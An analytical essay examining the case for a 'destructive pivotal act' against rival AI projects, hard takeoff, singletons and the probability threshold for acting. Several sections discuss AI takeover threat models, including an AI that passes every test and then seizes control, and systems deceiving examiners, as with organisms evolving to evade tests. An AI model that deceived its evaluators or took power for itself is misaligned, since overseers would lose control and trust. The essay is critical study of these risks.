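# Evidence for a destructive pivotal act, and how to test for a hard takeoff to a singleton

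## Pivotal acts, hard takeoff and singletons

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, usually by preventing anyone from building a catastrophic AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea. Many acts could qualify, and some would hurt nobody. A destructive pivotal act destroys or disables other people's AI hardware or projects without their consent.

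The argument for doing something so drastic depends on a prediction that AI systems will start to improve themselves and go from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or months, which is called a hard takeoff. Whoever is ahead when this happens would gain sole control of the world, becoming what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. Someone who believes all this, and who also thinks most AI projects are careless, may conclude that the first group with a controllable, very powerful AI should use it to stop the others, by force if necessary. If the prediction is wrong, that group will have made an irreversible attack on people who posed no such threat.

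### What counts as pivotal

The standard definition comes from Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Pivotal act*, which describes pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The article calls this a guarded definition, meaning that readers should take care not to stretch it. The worry is that people will argue for the importance of minor work through a chain of weak effects. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant proposes a paper on how robotic cars will put truckers out of work, mostly because the applicant knows how to finish it. If challenged on the paper's importance, the applicant can reply that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each link may contain some truth, but trucking jobs are one small influence among many on relations between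 countries, and an effect that is merely greater than zero is far from pivotal.

A safe AI can also fail the test. Yudkowsky imagines a system sealed off so thoroughly that it can only produce machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. It would benefit mathematics, but nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world, so the system wouldn't reduce the danger from other AI projects. He adds that MIRI would make such a system a research priority if someone thought of a use that would change this. His list of non-pivotal events also includes curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory.

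The article also illustrates pivotal acts with a deck of cards that holds a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Someone deals until the first ace appears. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. One that improved the odds of red by a single percentage point, from 50% to 51%, would be well worth playing but wouldn't count as pivotal, and one that slowed the dealing by 1% would hardly matter. Similarly, destroying rival projects may only delay superintelligence. If the owners rebuild and carry on as before, the attack was not pivotal unless somebody used the delay to change the outcome.

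Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered any event that would settle the long-run future, including the creation of an AI that kills everyone. The usage changed because researchers had no precise term for the good events alone. Arbital now reserves "pivotal act" for good events, calls the bad ones "existential catastrophes", and uses "astronomically significant event" for both. Under this definition, an actor can intend a pivotal act and have reasons to expect one, but whether its act was pivotal depends on how the world turns out.

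### Uploaded researchers and melted chips

The definition of a pivotal act does not require destruction, and in one of Yudkowsky's examples nobody outside the project loses anything. An AI can build advanced nanotechnology but is barred from modelling human minds in detail. Its operators tell it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They then upload fifty researchers and run them at ten thousand times normal speed, so that a century of thought takes less than four days. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers and users intend. But they would be thinking much faster than the rest of the world, and would have time to check their work.

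Arbital's other candidates include making some humans much more intelligent than anyone alive and using a limited AI to prevent any hostile superintelligence from arising. The second involves destruction, but the article describes the hoped-for version as temporary and causing only acceptable collateral damage.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, and the most famous one, is much blunter: "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which developers train and run most AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that the world cannot just decide against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, a leader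 that builds only a weak, safe system does not help, because that system cannot stop a careless competitor six months later. He concluded that the actors with AGI must use it for a pivotal act while their number is still "few or one".

Yudkowsky did not propose carrying out his example, in which tiny machines hunt for chips across the whole surface of the Earth. The machines would have to cope with an enormously complicated environment, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. He called the example a "mild overestimate" of the power a real act would need. He also chose it for a rhetorical reason. Every pivotal act he knew of was outside the range of politically acceptable ideas, and if this one outraged a listener, he could truthfully say that he did not advocate it.

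The example illustrates how much power a pivotal act would need, but Yudkowsky doesn't describe the act he would actually favour. Nobody can weigh the evidence for an act without knowing what it would damage and for how long. The example has also encouraged readers to treat "powerful" and "destructive" as the same thing, though the uploading example needs a comparably powerful AI and destroys nothing. Yudkowsky's further claim that no weak act would suffice is about how powerful the act must be, not how destructive.

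### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone came to follow and enforce would all qualify. A singleton can leave room for people with different aims, and it can form slowly, with no AI involved. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one.

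Bostrom saw attractions in a singleton. It could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot. But if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Today a state with ruinous policies loses people to emigration, falls behind its neighbours and may copy the more successful ones. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections, and good surveillance might let it last forever. He also warned that creating a singleton by force, while opponents still have significant powers, has drawbacks and risks.

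Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) proposed that a singleton could form through a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for an online reading group, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what counts as sufficient depends on the period, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. A group could also have the advantage and decline to rule, in which case no singleton would form.

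Shutting down every rival AI project comes very close to forming a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) observes that an actor who forcibly stopped all other AI programs would make its own dominance permanent. Even a group with no wish to govern would have to keep preventing new projects for as long as the danger lasted, which is already a large part of the first of Bostrom's two powers.

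### How fast is a hard takeoff?

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI within days to months, too fast for outsiders to respond. A gradual takeoff takes years, and weaker systems visibly change the world before the strongest ones exist. Writers define the boundary differently, and some no longer define it by calendar time. AI Impacts, a research group, lists Bostrom's categories alongside a measure from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano based on how quickly the world economy doubles. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* describes how people who discuss AI risk online commonly use the terms. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to ask how fast physical technology would advance once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers.

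| Source | Fast or hard | Slow, soft or gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, as AI Impacts gives him | Minutes to days | Decades or centuries (months or years count as "moderate") |
| LessWrong | Minutes, days or months | Years or decades |
| Christiano, as AI Impacts gives him | World output doubles in one year before it has completed a four-year doubling | A full four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling |
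| Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence | Months of software progress, then centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days | An unrecognisable world within a few years, with physical signs along the way |

Cotra calls slow what Bostrom would have called moderate, so two people can agree that takeoff will be slow and still expect very different things. Christiano's measure allows a comparison with the past. According to AI Impacts, world output has only twice doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long, once between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and once, most likely, between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. A takeoff that was fast in this sense would have no precedent in the last five thousand years. This is only a weak reason for caution about predicting one, because no earlier technology could do research on itself.

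In Cotra's version of the fast view, an outsider would see physical technology barely change while AI research accelerates inside data centres, and then suddenly change beyond recognition. On the slow view, the acceleration can't happen until machines can also do the physical work of making chips and everything chips depend on, so the outsider would see factories and products change first. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think that automating science would make research modestly faster or merely keep it from slowing down.

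### Three claims that can come apart

The case for a destructive act usually conflates claims about speed, concentration of power and misalignment. These claims are linked. For example, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes, and then disputes, the view that once AI can substantially speed up AI research, both AGI and a decisive strategic advantage are close. But each claim could be true while the other two were false.

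A hard takeoff need not produce a singleton. Suppose five companies in three countries reach human-level AI in the same month, because their researchers change jobs and read each other's papers. Six weeks later, all five have vastly superhuman systems that do what their owners ask, and nobody rules the world. Grace points out more generally that AI could outperform the rest of humanity combined without conferring a decisive advantage, because different parties control the copies. This scenario requires a close race, though. In the historical cases in Grace's notes, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers, and a six-week takeoff would turn a lead of that length into an enormous lead in capability.

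Even if progress takes twenty years and every AI system obeys, power could still become concentrated in one country or company, and the danger would then come from the intentions of the people giving the orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a country or company at the frontier might turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for instance by buying up rare earths, semiconductor materials and sites for power stations before others recognise their value.

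Misalignment can also occur without a hard takeoff or a singleton. AI might spread gradually through thousands of firms, with many systems pursuing goals their owners didn't intend and none strong enough to take over. Arbital gives a smaller example, in which robotic cars all malfunction at once and deliberately run over pedestrians. The event is horrible, but humanity moves on, and the deaths don't determine its long-run future.

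So evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support another. A measurement showing that AI doubles the pace of AI research is evidence about takeoff speed, but it doesn't show how far apart the leading projects are or whether anyone's systems can be trusted.

### Who would act?

The company that builds AGI first is the obvious candidate to carry out a destructive pivotal act. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a motive it calls benevolent preemption, in which an actor believes its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own and concludes that moving first will make everyone safer. The paper is about racing to build AGI, and prominent figures in the industry have already used this reasoning to justify taking part. A company that stopped its rivals by force would be extending the same reasoning. But several companies can each believe they are the safest,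 and at most one of them can be right.

A state has more legal authority and many more means of coercion, and its target might be another state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", and that there is no guarantee the United States would win. A state that is behind might also attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if the United States were clearly pulling away, China might have an incentive to stop it by force while it still could. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also raises the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the superintelligence turns it on their own government.

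A coalition could pursue the same end by consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries halt the advance of AI capabilities before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research. It argues that governments unconcerned about misalignment may still have reason to join because they fear war or a rival's dominance. Arbital counts a unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case of a pivotal act. A coalition that enforced its rules against countries outside it would face some of the same questions as a lone attacker.

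The last kind of actor is an AI under instruction, the limited "Task AGI" of Yudkowsky's examples. People choose the goal and the machine works out how to reach it, so the actor is both the people and the machine. The people may understand the politics but be unable to check the plan, and the machine may pursue the wrong things even if it can plan well. Grace similarly distinguishes the people who work on an AI project from those who control it, and adds that the people running the project may not be the ones who direct the resulting AI.

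These actors have different information. A company knows much more about its own systems than about its competitors', while a government may have intelligence about foreign laboratories but little understanding of the research. All of them would have to decide before they could observe how fast the takeoff was or who would control the result.

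## What must be true for a destructive act to be right

The case for attacking other AI projects depends on much more than a hard takeoff. It has at least seven premises:

1. A superintelligence that is not aligned with human interests would be catastrophic.
2. Takeoff will be hard.
3. The project in the lead will become a singleton.
4. Another project will soon build a catastrophic system unless someone stops it.
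5. Nothing less destructive would stop it.
6. The act would work, and its effect would last.
7. The actor and its AI are trustworthy enough to hold that much power.

Premises 1 to 4 describe a danger, and premises 5 to 7 describe a remedy. Most arguments about takeoff concern the danger, so someone who wins them must still defend the remedy.

### How bad, how fast and who ends up in charge

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that unaligned AI is dangerous if it can beat the best humans at tasks such as hacking, science or political strategy, make plans, and understand what it could gain from power over people. If such a system has aims its designers did not intend, money, computing power and influence would help it achieve nearly all of them. Carlsmith compares a failure to an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory rather than to a plane crash,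 where the damage is limited, because a capable AI can copy itself and become harder to stop as its power grows. He is 95% confident that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe.

However, a catastrophe need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the probability of a civilisation-scale AI disaster from the probability that humanity never recovers, and treats the second as needing its own argument. It also counts outcomes that involve no disaster, such as a gradual and permanent loss of control. Carlsmith also allows for recovery. He estimates a 40% chance that misaligned systems go on to disempower nearly everyone, given that they have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Smaller failures might lead to recalls, laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear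 power in the United States.

Corrections like these require time and an opponent weak enough to correct. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists four ways humanity might survive: the science stalls, governments ban the research, the AIs' own goals keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Only detection directly challenges premise 1, because in the other cases nobody builds an unaligned superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that detection would work for long, since ever more powerful systems would need ever more reliable safeguards. Replying to critics, they add that humanity may be unable to deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself. Premise 1 is probably the safest of the seven, but it is conditional and leaves open how likely anyone is to build such a system.

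Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, disputes the usual argument for a hard takeoff, which is that once AI can do AI research, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Christiano expects AI systems to do research much as humans do and to get better at it gradually, with no crucial moment at which an AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. He expects systems that speed up research a little to arrive well before systems that double its pace, and to speed up alignment work as well. Even so, he thinks it will probably take only years to go from AI with a large impact to a world transformed beyond recognition, and he sees a real chance that it will take months.

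Speed is also the main reason to expect a singleton, since it magnifies a small lead. Christiano doubts that the leader would be without competitors. He expects other AI systems to have already transformed research, or killed people in more boring ways, by the time any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology. He also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond to a developer approaching that kind of power. A defender of premise 3 can answer that governments respond only to what they notice, and that in a hard takeoff they might have only weeks to do so. Christiano himself thinks an abrupt AI "coup", with little opportunity for resistance, is quite possible. But this defence of premise 3 requires premise 2, because governments would have time to notice a takeoff that lasted ten years.

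### Would another project build it anyway?

Yudkowsky estimates that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. He bases this on the spread of chips and algorithms. As both improve, building AGI takes a smaller share of the world's computing power, so weaker and weaker actors can do it. If the strongest actors all abstain, they only postpone the problem.

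Christiano objects that the followers would be entering a different world. He uses "free energy" to describe the opportunities an unaligned AI could use to grow explosively, such as badly defended computers and unfilled profitable niches. Aligned AI systems could use these up first, advance alignment research, and demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. On this view, many ordinary uses of AI would together reduce the danger, and none of them would have to be pivotal.

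Some free energy would remain, though, because a well-behaved AI does not steal or blackmail, and those gains would still be available to an AI that does. Safe methods may also be more expensive or perform worse, and Carlsmith warns that without strong coordination this would put the more cautious actors at a disadvantage. Still, premise 4 assumes a lot, as a commenter on *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment* points out, because the need to enforce a ban after someone has built AGI depends almost entirely on alignment remaining unsolved. If the leader finds a cheap way to make AI safe and publishes it, most followers will have strong reason to use it.

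Premises 3 and 4 are also hard to hold together. The leader must be far ahead to take sole control, but the others must be close enough behind to make the danger urgent. Both can be true in a hard takeoff if the others are, say, six months behind. But then the leader has time for six months of vastly superhuman work, which makes it harder to believe that violence is the best plan it can find.

### "No pivotal weak acts"

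The strongest support for premise 5 is Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that "There are no pivotal weak acts." He argues that an AI that is safe only because it is weak could not prevent every other group from building AGI, since that takes a great deal of power over the world. He mocks the idea of setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything, which he says would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In a passage that the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes in *Practically a book review*, he adds that if the task didn't require superintelligence, people could go and do it now, but he knows of nothing they could do.

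Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he argues that it doesn't follow that the first group with AGI should destroy everyone else's hardware. Well before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those outsiders can then help with regulation. People who argue for force overlook this option because they assume the company must do everything itself.

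In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch describes how many actors might reach the same result together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part of it within their own jurisdictions. He thinks a process would be safer, partly because it can happen piece by piece. He also objects to how intending to act alone affects a laboratory and its rivals. He does not predict that humanity will manage to coordinate.

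Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run this system and monitor every computer in the world, what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused, and whether the resulting dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. This is a fair criticism of the example, since a device that disables computers against their owners' wishes is destructive whoever installed it. It is a weaker objection to the point about inference, because governments that have seen a convincing demonstration could also agree to inspections or limits on chips, which would make the attack unnecessary.

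Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied more fully. He too would like to find pivotal acts that are less destructive than melting GPUs and easier to align, and he would choose a process if it were the most promising option, but he objects to considering only processes. He suspects that something local and act-like will be necessary, and because the problem is already so constrained, he doesn't want to rule anything out. He also worries that a plan with many steps and participants makes it harder to find the part that is supposed to save the world and check it for flaws, and that committees will slow down projects that might have succeeded.

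Bensinger also distinguishes between "safer" in the sense of causing less harm directly and "safer" in the sense of reducing harm overall. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked testing. This reduced the harm that bad tests might have caused, but in his view the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a project that refuses to attempt any pivotal act may be less likely to cause a disaster itself but leave everyone more exposed to disasters that others cause.

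His argument gives a good reason to keep studying drastic options. It doesn't establish premise 5, which requires every gentler option to fail, and his interest in less destructive acts suggests that he hasn't ruled them out. Yudkowsky's claim doesn't establish it either, because a powerful act, such as uploading the fifty researchers, might destroy nothing. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes replacing "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", which doesn't specify the form of protection.

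Researchers have proposed many gentler options. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists cutting general AI funding and shifting people and money from riskier projects to safer ones. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen for a deal between the major powers to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one.

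These plans could easily fail. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a ban would have to hold for thousands of years even though every party would have an interest in breaking it, and that the line between permitted and forbidden systems would be blurry. Christiano agrees that persuading the world not to build powerful AI is a hard geopolitical problem, and the response to Covid made him more pessimistic about how humanity handles new dangers. But he still gives success much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival. He says that preferring an attack requires "extreme confidence about details of the policy situation". Premise 5 is therefore mainly a claim about politics, while Yudkowsky's expertise is in AI.

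The disagreement may be about whether to look for a decisive act at all, rather than only about particular policies. In a discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one participant argues that looking for a single decisive act replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one, and challenges readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. A lack of examples would show that such acts are rare, but not whether AI makes one necessary. Another participant finds the case against pivotal acts weak, arguing that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions.

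### Would the effect last?

Destroying hardware would slow AI down for a while. Carlsmith notes that a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and that making chips may take a long time, so a follower who lost everything could not catch up in six months. If all that matters is surviving the next few years, this is a serious argument for premise 6.

But the owners could rebuild the hardware, because they would still have their engineers, designs and published algorithms, and they would have a strong reason to rebuild somewhere better protected. Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such dangers, argues that the usual proposal leaves out its most important part. To prevent misaligned superintelligence permanently, the actor would have to stop people from making new chips, and people who didn't know why would rebel. The actor would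 therefore need to suppress humanity for as long as the danger lasted. Barten proposes an act based on communication instead.

An actor deciding whether to burn the world's GPUs is also deciding whether to begin policing that could last centuries. The burning itself may take a day, so an estimate that covers only that day leaves out most of the harm.

A defender can reply that the effect needs to last only until somebody solves alignment. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg describes how the actor might waste the time gained, even if it were unlimited. In his scenario, a group of people who have been enhancing their own intelligence in successive generations build a limited AI that uploads them, gives them unlimited time to think and removes every threat from competing projects. A majority can vote to launch a "Sovereign AI", which would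 shape the future according to goals they choose, or to take away a member's vote. The group plans to spend a long time checking a popular proposal for those goals.

Then the newest and most capable generation notices that the enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they may take away its votes, and it will permanently lose its say in what the Sovereign AI does. So it has a strong reason to push for a quick launch, and it is probably very persuasive. The group may launch a proposal that nobody has properly analysed, even without an outside rival. Cederborg calls this "internal time pressure".

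Such a proposal could quite plausibly have a hidden flaw. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. In one prominent version, people's wishes are represented as if in a parliament. Cederborg says this version would give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and that the problem went unnoticed for years.

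His scenario is very detailed, and he acknowledges that each detail makes it less likely, but the mechanism is ordinary politics. He also imagines a public referendum in which the launch requires a two-thirds majority. The supporters of one proposal have that majority today but are losing support every year, so they have a reason to vote now. Anyone who expects an attack to gain twenty years should therefore ask who will be in control during those years and whether they will have their own reasons to hurry.

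### Trusting the actor and its AI

Someone who accepts the earlier premises may find the standard for trust surprisingly low. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI able to perform a pivotal task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He is comparing this risk, which is appalling by any normal standard, with the near-certain death of everyone. If the chance of disaster without the act is instead only 10%, the same AI looks like by far the greater threat.

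The AI is hard to trust because its operators cannot rehearse shutting down the world's AI projects, or learn from repeated failures as engineers usually do. Passing tests may also be little reason to trust it. Carlsmith recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from reproducing too fast. His program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test. When Ofria randomised the test conditions, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so they sometimes passed the test and reproduced fast afterwards. The organisms did this without understanding it, and an AI that understood its situation could deceive its examiners much more deliberately.

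Christiano is more hopeful about the machine because researchers can study deception in weaker systems ahead of time, and because in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. Easier checking helps more with a mathematical proof or a piece of alignment research than with a secret worldwide operation whose consequences depend on how millions of people react.

He is less hopeful about the people. The overwhelming power that would let a company restrict access to computers would also let it dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. A sensible actor might promise to use its AI for one limited task and leave all lasting decisions to the rest of humanity. But if the ban requires continuous enforcement, the actor can't keep that promise for a long time. The longer the effect must last, the longer the people in charge,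 their successors and their machines must all remain trustworthy.

### A correct forecast and a wrong act

Suppose a company's AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman in three weeks, and no government can resist it. Then premises 2 and 3 are true. Suppose also that the company invites officials from the major powers to watch what the system can do, and within a month they agree to an inspected halt. An attack would have needlessly destroyed other people's property and possibly killed people, so premise 5 is false.

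The story can also go wrong after the attack. The company could destroy its rivals' chips but decline to police the planet. If, four years later, several armies are guarding new chip factories and their governments are unwilling to discuss safety, premise 6 is false. Premise 7 is false if the AI behaves perfectly in every test, then uses the authority it received for the operation to take control for itself. In that case, the company has caused the catastrophe it was trying to prevent.

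The company could not tell from proof of a hard takeoff which of these stories it was in. Such proof might even weaken the case for acting. A fast takeoff leaves less time to negotiate, which makes premise 5 more plausible, but as Carlsmith observes, it also leaves the world less time to gain experience with alignment failures. The company would have had only a few weeks to study the machine it was about to rely on.

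### Multiplying the premises

If the seven premises are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9^7, or about 48%. Someone with that much confidence in each premise should still think it slightly more likely than not that at least one is false. To be 90% confident in the whole argument, they would need to be about 98.5% confident in each premise.

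The premises are not independent, though. In general, one multiplies the probability of the first premise by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given both, and so on. The answer can move a long way in either direction:

| Assumption about the seven premises | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|
| 80% each, independent | 21% |
| 90% each, independent | 48% |
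| 95% each, independent | 70% |
| 90% each, and no two are ever false together | 30% |
| 90% each, and all are true or false together | 90% |

Positive correlation between the premises raises the chance that all of them are true. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the world suits the argument, making each premise 98% likely, and a 20% chance that it doesn't, making each 58% likely, with the premises independent within each kind of world. Each premise still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all seven are true is now 70%. Premises 2 and 3 may be positively correlated, since a hard takeoff makes it easier for the leader to become a singleton.

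Other premises make each other less likely. A leader powerful enough to rule the world has more alternatives to destruction than a weak one does, so accepting premise 3 should reduce confidence in premise 5. If that confidence falls from 90% to 70% and the other six factors stay at 90%, the combined probability falls to 37%. A person who estimated each premise separately would miss this dependence.

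Carlsmith used this kind of multiplication to estimate the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave his six premises conditional probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he revised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very rough.

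Yudkowsky distrusts the whole method. *The multiple stage fallacy* discusses an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. Once Trump had passed four, the same reasoning implied 25%, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won. Yudkowsky thinks Silver failed to imagine how different the race would look if Trump had already survived the early stages. He adds that people often forget other routes to the same result and avoid giving any stage an extreme probability, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

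This last criticism applies to the seven premises. If premise 6 is split in two, that the act works and that its effect lasts, and each gets 90%, the total drops from 48% to 43%. Merging premises 2 and 3 into one at 90% raises it to 53%. The total changes in both cases even though the facts are the same. But Carlsmith points out that some things do require many conditions, and that packing them into one or two premises hides this. Jeff Kaufman made a similar defence after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chances that cryonics will work. He replied that he had already used conditional probabilities, and that he wanted more examples before calling the method a fallacy.

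The 48% is also only the chance that this particular argument is sound, and the act might be right for other reasons. If takeoff were gradual and no singleton formed, an actor with the means to stop a dangerous project might still have a case based on the remaining five premises, which have a 59% chance of all being true if each is 90% likely. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes to a conclusion and adds them up can make almost anything seem likely. Adding the 48% to the 59% would double-count, because the five premises hold whenever all seven do.

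Multiplying the probabilities is still useful for showing which disagreements matter. Suppose someone who has followed the takeoff debate closely gives premises 1 to 4 a probability of 99% each, but has no idea about premises 5 to 7 and gives each of them 50%. If the premises are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 12%. Certainty about the first four would raise it only to 12.5%.

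## How certain the actor would have to be

Nobody can prove a forecast about AI in advance, so an actor considering a destructive act has to decide what probability is high enough to justify it. The usual method is to find the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected loss. Depending on the assumptions, this threshold can be 33%, above 90% or close to zero.

### The threshold formula

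Let p be the probability that the world model (premises 1 to 4) is true. Under this model, takeoff will be hard, the leader will gain sole control, and without intervention somebody will soon build a catastrophic AI. The catastrophe would do damage L. The destructive act averts it with probability q, and does damage C whether or not the world model is true.

An actor that does nothing has an expected loss of pL. One that attacks has an expected loss of p(1 − q)L + C. Attacking is better when pqL > C, or

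p > C/(qL).

Suppose the catastrophe's harm, L, is 100, the attack's harm, C, is 10, and the attack has a 30% chance of working. The threshold is then 10/(0.3 × 100), or about 33%.

Weather forecasters use a simpler version. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers someone who can pay C to avoid losing L in a hazard such as a freezing day. If they know only how often the hazard occurs, they should protect themselves whenever its probability exceeds C/L. Stephenson's typical figure for C/L is one tenth, so they should act if the chance of frost is above 10%. The AI example has the same ratio but a higher threshold, because the attack usually fails, while protection against frost always works in Stephenson's model.

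If q were below 10%, the threshold would be above 100%, and even certainty would not justify the attack. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He asks how certain you must be that your child has terminal cancer before you start killing puppies. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, so your certainty is irrelevant. In his view, individual attacks on AI companies are just as useless. If one company collapses, others buy the chips it would have bought, and if one researcher leaves, somebody else makes the same discovery a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research, he argues, would make everyone die slightly later rather than save 5% of humanity.

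An attack can also make matters worse. *You can't trust violence* (2026) warns that terrorism would discredit the people who worry about AI, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and turn AI into a matter of national security, which would make international cooperation harder. This is a good answer to those who say that anyone who really believed in the danger would be bombing AI companies, but a weaker one to a group whose AI could stop every AI project in the world at once. For such a group, q might be high, but nobody has tried anything similar, so there is no record from which to estimate it.

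The other quantities are also guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is common in risk management, where people often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities from expert judgement. Refusing to estimate does not avoid the choice, because doing nothing is one of the options.

### When a milder measure is available

The formula compares the attack with doing nothing, but there are usually other options. Suppose a milder measure, such as a negotiated limit on training, has a 20% chance of averting the catastrophe and does 1 unit of harm. Compared with that measure, the attack is ten percentage points more likely to succeed and does 9 more units of harm. It is better only if p × 0.1 × 100 > 9, so the threshold for p rises from 33% to 90%.

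With these numbers, the actor should do nothing if p is below 5%, take the milder measure if p is between 5% and 90%, and attack only if p is above 90%. If the milder measure were slightly more likely to succeed, at 21%, the threshold for attacking would rise to 100%. Above 21%, even complete confidence in the world model would not justify an attack.

The threshold can also fall quickly. If the attack had a 60% chance of working, it would beat the milder measure at any probability above 22.5%. So people who agree about takeoff can reasonably disagree about the attack because they differ about diplomacy. The actor could also wait, and whatever it would learn by waiting raises the threshold further.

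### When the act causes the catastrophe

So far the attack has had a fixed cost. But an attack on other countries' computers could start a nuclear war, the AI that carries it out could turn on its operators, or the operators could establish a tyranny that never ends. Let h be the probability that the attack causes a catastrophe of size L in a world where none was coming. If the world model is true, q already allows for the chance that the attack makes things worse. The threshold against doing nothing becomes

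p > (C + hL)/((q + h)L).

The table uses the same costs and success rates as before, and assumes that the milder measure cannot cause a catastrophe.

| Chance that a mistaken attack causes a catastrophe | Threshold against doing nothing | Threshold against the milder measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 90% |
| 1% | 35% | 91% |
| 5% | 43% | 93% |
| 10% | 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 60% | 97% |

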